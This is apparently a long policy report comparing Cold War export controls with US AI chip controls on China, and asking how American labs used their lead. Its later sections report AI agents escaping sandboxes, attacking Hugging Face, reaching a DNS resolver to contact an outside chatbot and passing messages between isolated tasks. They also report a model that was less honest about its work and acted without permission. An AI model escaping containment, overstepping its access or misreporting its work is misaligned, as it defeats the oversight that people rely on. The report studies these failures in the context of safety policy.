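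Both companies got licences by misdescribing the goods. Galeev and Sastry write that the Norwegian trade ministry recorded the controls as spare parts for a civilian plant, while the Japanese ministry recorded the machines as an older model that CoCom did not restrict. Unlike most smugglers, the companies did not send the equipment through a third country. The suppliers also adjusted the software at the Soviet plant.

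The sale included nearly everything the Defense Science Board had warned against in 1976. It supplied a machine that completes a production line, the programs to run it and experts to explain it. The 1987 panel thought that losing a few units of most products did little military harm, because the Soviets could rarely reproduce them, but that a few machines that make other products could equip a whole fleet. Its example was the precision grinders for ball bearings that the Soviets had earlier bought legally.

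The 1991 panel stated that the Soviets used the machines to mass-produce quieter propellers, and that this made it substantially harder for the United States to find and follow their submarines and surface ships. Its brief account gives no noise measurements. After the $17 million sale became public in 1987, congressional critics put the damage at $30 billion. Merton points out that this figure rested mainly on a claim that the United States would have to replace all its nuclear submarines, which he calls hyperbolic. A sounder estimate would have been based on how long the Soviets would have needed to make such propellers without the machines, and what the US Navy had to spend in that time beyond its existing plans.

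Espionage is another possible explanation for the quieter submarines. John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, sold the Soviets secret codes and thousands of documents for nearly two decades until his arrest in 1985. The Soviets could have learned from the navy's messages how easily Americans tracked their submarines by sound, which would have given them a reason to make the submarines quieter long before Toshiba Machine delivered anything. The submarines NATO called Victor III, which were quieter than their predecessors, entered service in the late 1970s, about five years before the machines arrived. Quietness also depends on the engines, how they are mounted and the hull's coating.

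The first improvements came too early for the machines to have caused them, but the machines may have contributed to later ones. The Soviets may have learned what to fix from Walker's information and used the machines to fix it on many more vessels. The 1991 panel mentions Walker only as an example of espionage and does not assess how much of the change was due to him. Export controls could not have stopped him, and if his information started the Soviet effort, a perfect embargo would have delayed quieter submarines but not prevented them.

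Congress responded in 1988 with a law that shut companies convicted of such sales out of the American market for two to five years. Other large diversions had drawn a much weaker reaction. Galeev and Sastry attribute part of the anger to American fear of Japanese competition in technology.

### What the Americans did with the lead

The Defense Science Board's 1976 study, often called the Bucy report after its chairman, Fred Bucy of the chip maker Texas Instruments, made lead time the stated purpose of export controls. Officials were to judge a country by what its factories could already make and by how fast it was improving. According to the task force, a country with few engineers and little research would advance slowly, while one with good industry and research would keep pace with the United States unaided. A country with good industry and active foreign teachers would advance fastest,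 and the task force counted the Soviet Union among those able to benefit from such teaching. The task force thought controls worked best in fields that were changing quickly, where old knowledge soon lost its value.

The task force distrusted promises about how a buyer would use a technology. A government can refuse to send spare parts for a misused computer, but it cannot take back what engineers have learned. Companies stood to gain commercially from the task force's advice to free most finished products from control. Only six of its fifteen members came from companies, but company executives filled most of the seats on the four subcommittees whose reports it relied on. Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the chip subcommittee.

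The report is mostly about how to keep a lead. Its one recommendation for using a lead is to continue research and development, so that the next advance arrives before the last one has spread. George Heilmeier, a member of the task force, could act on this as director of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. DARPA was soon paying for a new generation of weapons based on electronics.

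Those weapons became part of the Pentagon's offset strategy. The Warsaw Pact had far more tanks and guns in Europe than NATO, and matching them would have been very expensive. From 1977, Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, and William Perry, his head of research and engineering, worked to offset this advantage with better technology. They backed guided missiles and bombs, satellite navigation, stealth aircraft, and airborne radar that could find tanks far behind the front. In a project called Assault Breaker, DARPA tried to link such a radar to missiles that would scatter small guided weapons over an advancing armoured column. All of these needed compact, reliable computers, which the Soviets had the most trouble making.

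The West's technological lead was smaller in deployed weapons than in the laboratory. The 1987 panel found that many Soviet weapons in service were as modern as Western ones, although the technology behind them was on average years behind. The Soviet military had priority access to the country's best engineers and materials, while Western forces bought so slowly that their electronics were often older than what ordinary companies could buy. If a government takes ten years to put a new chip into a missile, it gains little from an embargo that delays its rival by two years. The panel wanted faster development and purchasing as well as better controls.

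In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, warned publicly that accurate conventional weapons were becoming almost as destructive as nuclear ones. The CIA analysts expected the Soviets to put more advanced electronics into their own weapons to stay competitive. American forces first used many of the new weapons together against Iraq in 1991, about fourteen years after Brown and Perry began. That was longer than the Soviet lag, but the United States had the time because the Soviet Union was not catching up.

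Brown and Perry's strategy had a purpose related to safety, although they had not slowed anything down to make the weapons safer. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a war in Europe, and supporters of the new conventional weapons argued that it would have less reason to do so if its army could stop Soviet tanks without nuclear weapons. This gave the lead a protective use, although it worked by producing more military power. The new weapons could also have made a crisis more dangerous if Soviet leaders feared that accurate missiles would destroy their headquarters and nuclear forces before they could respond.

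## Controls on AI chips since 2022 and the lead they have produced

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. With CoCom gone, Washington had no standing committee of allies to agree on a common list of controlled goods. It relied largely on a rule that extends American export law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, including nearly every advanced chip.

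### What each rule denied

Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* that the first Trump administration had already barred Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, from using TSMC's factories and had kept ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China. The 2022 rule extended the controls to AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export rules, would normally refuse a licence for any chip above a set performance level. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, then designed slower versions for China that fell just under the limit.

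BIS rewrote the limit in October 2023 to catch those versions. It also extended the controls on chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. From that November, companies headquartered in China needed a licence even for chips going to subsidiaries elsewhere. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI chips. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres owned by others, because the law covered sales but not remote use.

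In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered the weights of some AI models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. For a year afterwards, exporters were unsure which of the older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reports that subsidiaries of Chinese companies in countries such as Malaysia may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences during that time. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated that the 2023 requirement had been in force all along, but it let genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they already had, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

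Officials also used the controls to bargain with China. In April 2025 they stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July they allowed them again. In September BIS extended its blacklists to companies at least 50 percent owned by blacklisted firms. But China had leverage over Western industry that the Soviet Union never had, because American manufacturers need the rare earth metals it exports. BIS suspended the extension after six weeks, and Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one-year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion* (2025) explains that China in return suspended new controls on rare earth exports.

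In January 2026 BIS began reviewing sales of the H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell, case by case. An independent laboratory must check every shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia's newest chips stayed off limits.

The rule of 19 November 2026 extended chip controls to rented compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for chips anywhere in the world if a data centre uses them to supply "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American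 companies.

A Chinese developer can still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres, which is enough for experiments but not for training a frontier model in one place. The rule does not restrict distillation, and it repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights.

### The compute lead

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, Parrack (2026) puts the compute lead at about nine to one and calls the analysis preliminary. Two weeks later Dan Wang, writing for the Hoover Institution in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put it at roughly seven to one. Anthropic cites a study that projects a lead of about eleven to one if Washington closes the loopholes. It also cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power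 as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

| Ratio | Source | What it compares | Interest of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | Parrack | AI compute of the two countries | Argues that the United States can afford to slow down |
| 7 to 1 | Wang, in Freedom Frequency | Compute capacity of the two countries | No commercial stake evident |
| 11 to 1 | Study that Anthropic cites | Forecast with stricter controls | Anthropic gains if controls hold back Chinese rivals |
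| 25 to 1 | Analysis that Anthropic cites | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | The same |

The last ratio is much larger because it compares one year's production by two companies. Chinese developers also use other Chinese chips, Nvidia chips they bought before the rules, and American chips they have smuggled or rented. The national ratios don't show how each country divides its compute among developers. Parrack estimates that one leading American developer has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. The gap is far wider for China's smaller companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu AI together.

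### Chinese chip production

Chan's figures show that China's chip industry is large and growing. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, planned to make 500,000. Nvidia held at least 90 percent of the Chinese market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips made up 41 percent of it.

These chips are slower than Nvidia's, and China has trouble making them in quantity. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, Chinese factories must use older lithography and expose the same layer of a chip several times, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. China also cannot yet make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Huawei partly compensates by linking hundreds of chips into one system, which uses more electricity.

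Chinese factories aim to raise output of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a year within one to two years. That target seems inconsistent with the analysis Anthropic cites, in which Huawei's computing output falls from 4 to 2 percent of Nvidia's. If Huawei's output rose fivefold over that period, Nvidia's would have to rise tenfold. The factories will probably miss their target, or the analysis is too pessimistic about Huawei. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

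### The model gap

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that the American lead in AI models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The most complete independent test came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip rules.

In April 2026 CAISI tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro model on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It used a statistical model to estimate each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty from the record of which models had solved which tasks. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

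On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the same model looked only two months behind. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included two private ones, whose answers developers could not have trained on. The model's gap with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 depended heavily on the test. DeepSeek scored 90 percent to GPT-5.5's 96 on a set of difficult science questions, but 44 to 78 on a private test of translating programs between computer languages.

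Every model to top Epoch AI's combined benchmark index since 2023 has been American. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on hacking skills alone. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, AISI found that recent Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

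| Source | What it measured | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Combined index, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks | About 8 |
| DeepSeek's results, as CAISI read them | Benchmarks DeepSeek selected | About 2 |
| AISI, in Import AI | Hacking tasks, open-weight models | 4 to 7 |
| Wang, in Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | Overall judgement | 6 to 9 |

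In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in one ranking of front-end coding. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed that it was far behind the strongest American models in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. In tests on 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the American models did so on an average of 20.

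Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which cannot be converted into months. The Stanford AI Index put the best US and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 6 percent in June 2026, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. How much a gap of a few points matters depends on how close the models are to a perfect score.

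These comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test. If an American company keeps its best model for internal use, the real gap is larger than the measured one.

### Why nine times the compute buys only months

A model's ability rises with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute adds the same amount of ability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) tested this on two families of models, one American and one Chinese, by comparing training compute with the length of task each model could complete, and found a similar relationship in both. The paper also estimated that better algorithms make compute about 3.5 times more effective each year.

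The compute used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year. Algorithmic efficiency has grown about 3.5-fold a year, so effective training compute grows about 14-fold a year (4 × 3.5). If two developers have the same algorithms and grow at the same rate, the follower's lag in years is the logarithm of the ratio of their compute divided by the logarithm of 14.

| Leader's compute, relative to the follower's | Expected lag |
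|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months |
| 3.5 times | 6 months |
| 9 times | 10 months |
| 25 times | 15 months |

By this rough calculation, a ratio of 3.5 between individual developers gives almost the lag that Epoch AI and CAISI measured. A given compute lead amounts to more time when the whole field moves more slowly. If effective compute grew only fivefold a year, a ratio of 3.5 would give a lag of about nine months.

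The calculation leaves out the leader's advantage in research. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. Research is hard to divide among many machines because some experiments must wait for the results of others. An advantage of that size should still have widened the gap since 2023, but the measurements show no widening trend. The follower has evidently been matching some of the leader's progress with less effort than the leader needed.

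### How compute and capabilities leak

Chinese developers get American chips by smuggling and renting them. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That is about a seventh of what Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese buyers of AI hardware, plans to spend on AI in a year. Criminal cases cover only the shipments that investigators found, so they give a minimum for the total amount smuggled.

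Chinese companies could legally rent American chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on American chips in south-east Asian data centres, according to press reports that Anthropic cites. After the November rule, data centres in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, which is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand, though other causes are possible.

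Distillation lets a developer benefit from American compute without using American chips. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records. In one case from 2024, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, translated them, and turned them into 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. According to a former Alibaba engineer, the American company pays for the hard thinking once, and the Chinese team can then use the answer repeatedly.

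Informed people disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Chan also sees it as one factor, because distillation improves a model only up to a point and Chinese researchers publish original work that their American colleagues respect. Anthropic and OpenAI, which describe distillation as theft or an attack, also lose business to the cheaper models it helps to produce.

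Stealing an American model's weights would close the model gap at once, though the compute lead would remain. Parrack cites a 2024 study by the research institute RAND, which found that leading developers were not on course to protect themselves against a determined state.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers could do alone from what they derive from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. If the second part is large, today's gap understates how far behind China would be without American help.

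### Whether controls make Chinese developers stronger

Critics of the controls argue that scarcity has led Chinese companies to use computing power more efficiently. Chan describes some of their methods, including mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each word, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. American developers use these methods too, but Chinese developers depend on them. CAISI's tests support the critics on cost. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, by up to 53 percent, though it cost 41 percent more on one.

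Anthropic replies that efficiency multiplies compute but cannot replace it. A method that halves the cost of training helps a company with ten times the chips just as much, and finding such methods takes many experiments. Chinese developers have also published much of what they learned, so their American rivals can adopt it. The reply is persuasive about the race for the best model but weaker for ordinary uses, where a cheap model that is eight months old may be good enough to win customers.

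Chan thinks the American controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry in the medium and long term, much as the 1962 pipe embargo pushed the Soviets to expand their own production. Anthropic points out that Beijing started its big chip programmes years before 2022 and has still not caught up. But those programmes lacked customers, since Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia. The controls removed Nvidia as a supplier and gave Huawei and Cambricon a home market, along with engineers at AI companies who now help improve their software.

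### How much delay the controls caused

The United States would have had a compute lead even without controls, because its companies spend far more. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. The controls cause some of this gap in spending, since a Chinese company will not budget for chips it cannot buy. But Chinese start-ups also have much less access to capital than their American rivals.

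Chan argues that Beijing cares less about building the most powerful model than about putting AI into factories, hospitals and robots. A government with those aims might accept a lag of several months even with free access to chips. China's research talent partly offsets these disadvantages. Researchers from China wrote up to half of the papers at some leading AI conferences, but many of the best move to American companies for higher pay and more compute.

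The strongest evidence that the controls cause delay comes from executives at several Chinese developers, who say a shortage of chips is their main constraint. One said the effect of American supply was "huge, really huge". Their complaints are more credible than Soviet lobbying was, because they contradict Beijing's official line that the controls are futile.

Estimating how many months of the gap are due to the controls requires a guess about how much compute Chinese developers would have had without them. If the leading American developer would have had twice its Chinese counterpart's compute under free access to chips, instead of 3.5 times, the calculation above gives a lag of about three months instead of six. The controls would then account for two or three months of the gap. If free access would have erased the difference in compute, they would account for all six. The lower estimate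 seems closer because American companies spend much more, but nobody has measured it.

The controls may only now be starting to constrain Chinese developers, who trained their models of 2023 to 2025 partly on chips bought before the rules or on weaker versions that Nvidia could still sell them. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) missed its November release date for a model of about three trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new limits on rented compute could push the launch into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released a model a quarter of that size, which it says performs like much larger ones.

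People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The sources are anonymous, and a company that depends on rented chips has reason to make the threat sound serious. If the forecast is right, a single interval would add at least six months of delay, about twice what the controls seem to have caused in their first four years.

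## What American companies and the government have done with the AI lead

American developers have been several months ahead of their Chinese rivals since 2023, and they have mostly used the time to build the next model. From July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or delayed some of their work for safety reasons. The stoppages were short, and OpenAI's followed accidents.

### Policy in Washington

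President Trump's first decisions on AI favoured speed. On the day he returned to office in January 2025, he revoked an order by President Biden that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, usually called the AI Action Plan. It compared the AI race to the space race and proposed to win by cutting regulation, speeding up permits for data centres and exporting American AI to allies. The plan also told agencies to fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and to test frontier models for risks to national security. The plan neither asked nor required companies to slow down.

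By the autumn of 2026 the government was paying more attention to accidents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits the White House with setting up a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents, and says its Accord on Super Intelligence favours placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Both would help officials learn about a failure sooner, but neither would make anyone develop AI more slowly. When OpenAI held back its Astra model in August, a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Washington decides how much compute China can buy or rent, but has left American companies to decide how to use the time this gains.

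### Releases and research

American AI companies showed little sign of restraint in their releases that autumn. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). On 18 November Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

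Research also sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers believed much of the gain came from AI helping with the work.

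### How much compute goes to safety

How a company divides its chips is better evidence of its priorities than what it says. Developers use compute to serve customers, build stronger models (capability research) and make those models less dangerous (safety research). Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that one frontier developer's 2026 accounts show at least 73 percent of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure combines capability and safety research. For modeling purposes, Gan assumes 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, but the true safety share is unknown.

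OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety compute in 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. Because the pledge was based on existing compute, its share of the total would shrink as the company grew. If a company's compute quadruples every year, as in Gan's scenario, 20 percent of its 2023 compute equals about 0.3 percent of the total three years later. OpenAI broke up the responsible team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised amount. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for a much larger commitment, with at least a third of AI research budgets going to safety and ethical use.

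Gan's model also gives a rough estimate of how much a larger safety share would slow capability research. In the model, as in Parrack's estimate, research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, so halving the compute for capability research cuts its pace to about 71 percent of what it was. If a company with the 50/5/45 split moved half of its capability compute to safety, its safety research would have six times as much compute. By Gan's formula, with the company's total compute still growing, capability work that used to take a year would take about 15 months. The three-month delay would use up a quarter to a half of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

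A company could take the chips from customers instead of from research. Gan finds that cutting capability research sacrifices less than cutting service to customers once research uses more than about 64 percent of compute. By that test, the developer whose accounts he cites should slow its research first. The threshold depends on how much customers would gain if the company finished stronger models sooner, which nobody has observed.

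### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI was the first to pause training, after an accident. In July 2026, thousands of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a sandbox, a closed testing environment. Hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and late that month paused some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

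OpenAI's second reason was early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. That policy, the Preparedness Framework, had committed OpenAI to pausing development if a model reached that level. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

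The pause covered only part of the company's work. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on models it meant to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many research jobs involving Astra or hacking stayed on hold after the two weeks, until they could meet stricter security rules. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run also stayed on hold. In the meantime, OpenAI did smaller training runs to gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The length of the hold on the largest run may matter more than the two weeks, since that run would presumably have advanced the frontier most.

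The new safeguards failed within five weeks of their announcement. On 20 September an agent working on an information search found that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that turns web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use. The agent used it to send questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models but kept ChatGPT running for the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives 1 October as the end of the pause.

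OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which it published on 23 October, describes agents that escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and passed messages between tasks that should have been isolated. Although OpenAI had not halted for this purpose, the halt gave its staff time to find flaws in its containment that they had missed. The test moratorium had similarly given staff at Los Alamos time to find flaws they had missed.

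### A cancelled release

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without help, but that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done and would push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

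OpenAI cancelled the model because of its own tests, not because of an accident. The faults would also have annoyed paying customers, so the company had both safety and commercial reasons for the decision. The cancellation delayed a product more than it delayed research. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. By 18 November a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was near the top of Artificial Analysis's ranking of public models.

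### Anthropic's delay

In February 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. Its explanation discussed the effects of one developer pausing alone. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the work had not gone well enough by January.

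Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had also delayed some launches by suspending the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse. Within the company, it limited the use of one frontier model until it had done more tests.

In recent months Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff from the teams that build and run its models to work on alignment, security and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers. Anthropic employs thousands of people, but losing these staff may seriously affect their former teams. Some earlier transfers followed incidents. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work after its models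 broke out of test environments run with outside partners that summer.

The delay will set progress back by less than six weeks. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). The security work described in the same report includes separate computing clusters for sensitive models, cleaner training data and in-house replacements for outside software. According to Constantin, Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

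Under Anthropic's other new rule, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small first step towards the longer one he wants in law. Researchers can still use the previous model during those 14 days, so the rule slows their work only slightly. If a new model makes research a quarter faster, two weeks without it means losing about three days of progress. The wait gives safety staff two weeks to study the model before researchers use it to develop its successor.

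### Whether the lead over China made these steps possible

The table compares each step with Amodei's estimate of a 6- to 12-month lead.

| Step | Dates | Length | Share of the lead | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | From late July 2026 | 2 weeks; largest run held longer | 4 to 8 percent | Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | 11 days | 3 to 6 percent | Escape from a sandbox |
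| GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled | 28 September 2026 | Some weeks, until its successor | Delayed a product, not research | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | November 2026 to January 2027 | At least 6 weeks | At least 12 to 23 percent | A higher standard, no incident |
| Anthropic's wait before research use | After each new frontier model | 14 days | At most 4 to 8 percent | Experiment |

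The lead made the two pauses easier, but OpenAI would probably have had to pause even if it had been level with its Chinese rivals. Its agents had attacked another company, and its written policy required a halt once Astra became dangerous enough.

Anthropic's delay can more plausibly be called lead time spent on safety. The company was not responding to an emergency, and Amodei measured the six weeks against the distance to Chinese models. He also argued that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), otherwise a critic, agrees with him on this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But the lead had been about as long in 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic did not delay its training in this way. By November 2026, the models' behaviour and the amount of public criticism had changed. A lead of several months seems to have been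 necessary for the delay but not sufficient.

### What stands in the way

Each leading American company's nearest competitor is another American company. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because these companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its closest domestic rival loses half of that lead in a six-week delay, even if it has nothing to fear from China. Anthropic may have lost less, because OpenAI had just been through two pauses and a cancelled release. A commenter on the forum LessWrong noted that OpenAI's safety problems that autumn had slowed it by about the same amount. If so, the two companies kept their relative positions through a coincidence that neither can rely on in future.

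An agreement would solve the problem, but antitrust law makes one risky. American law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, so although a company may delay its own model, a court could see two companies that agree to delay theirs as a cartel. On 18 September 2026, days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption covering talks about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed the idea of guidance from regulators.

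In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for "collective action among frontier labs" and government measures to change incentives and make monitoring easier. No such arrangement existed when either company slowed down, so each decided alone what to stop and for how long.

Anthropic's shares, which began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. This is weak evidence that investors like caution. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had been circulating since the weekend, and a strong research result could have raised the price whatever the company did about training. Business customers are a more lasting source of pressure. They plan their products around expected releases, and Rojas suggests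 that a slower schedule could help OpenAI and Google in that market.

Many employees want more caution than their companies have shown. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would not slow the race if the company used those models to speed up its own research. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

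### Too little, or a gift to China

Many safety-focused critics think these steps are too small. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's example pushes other companies to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt better safety practices. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

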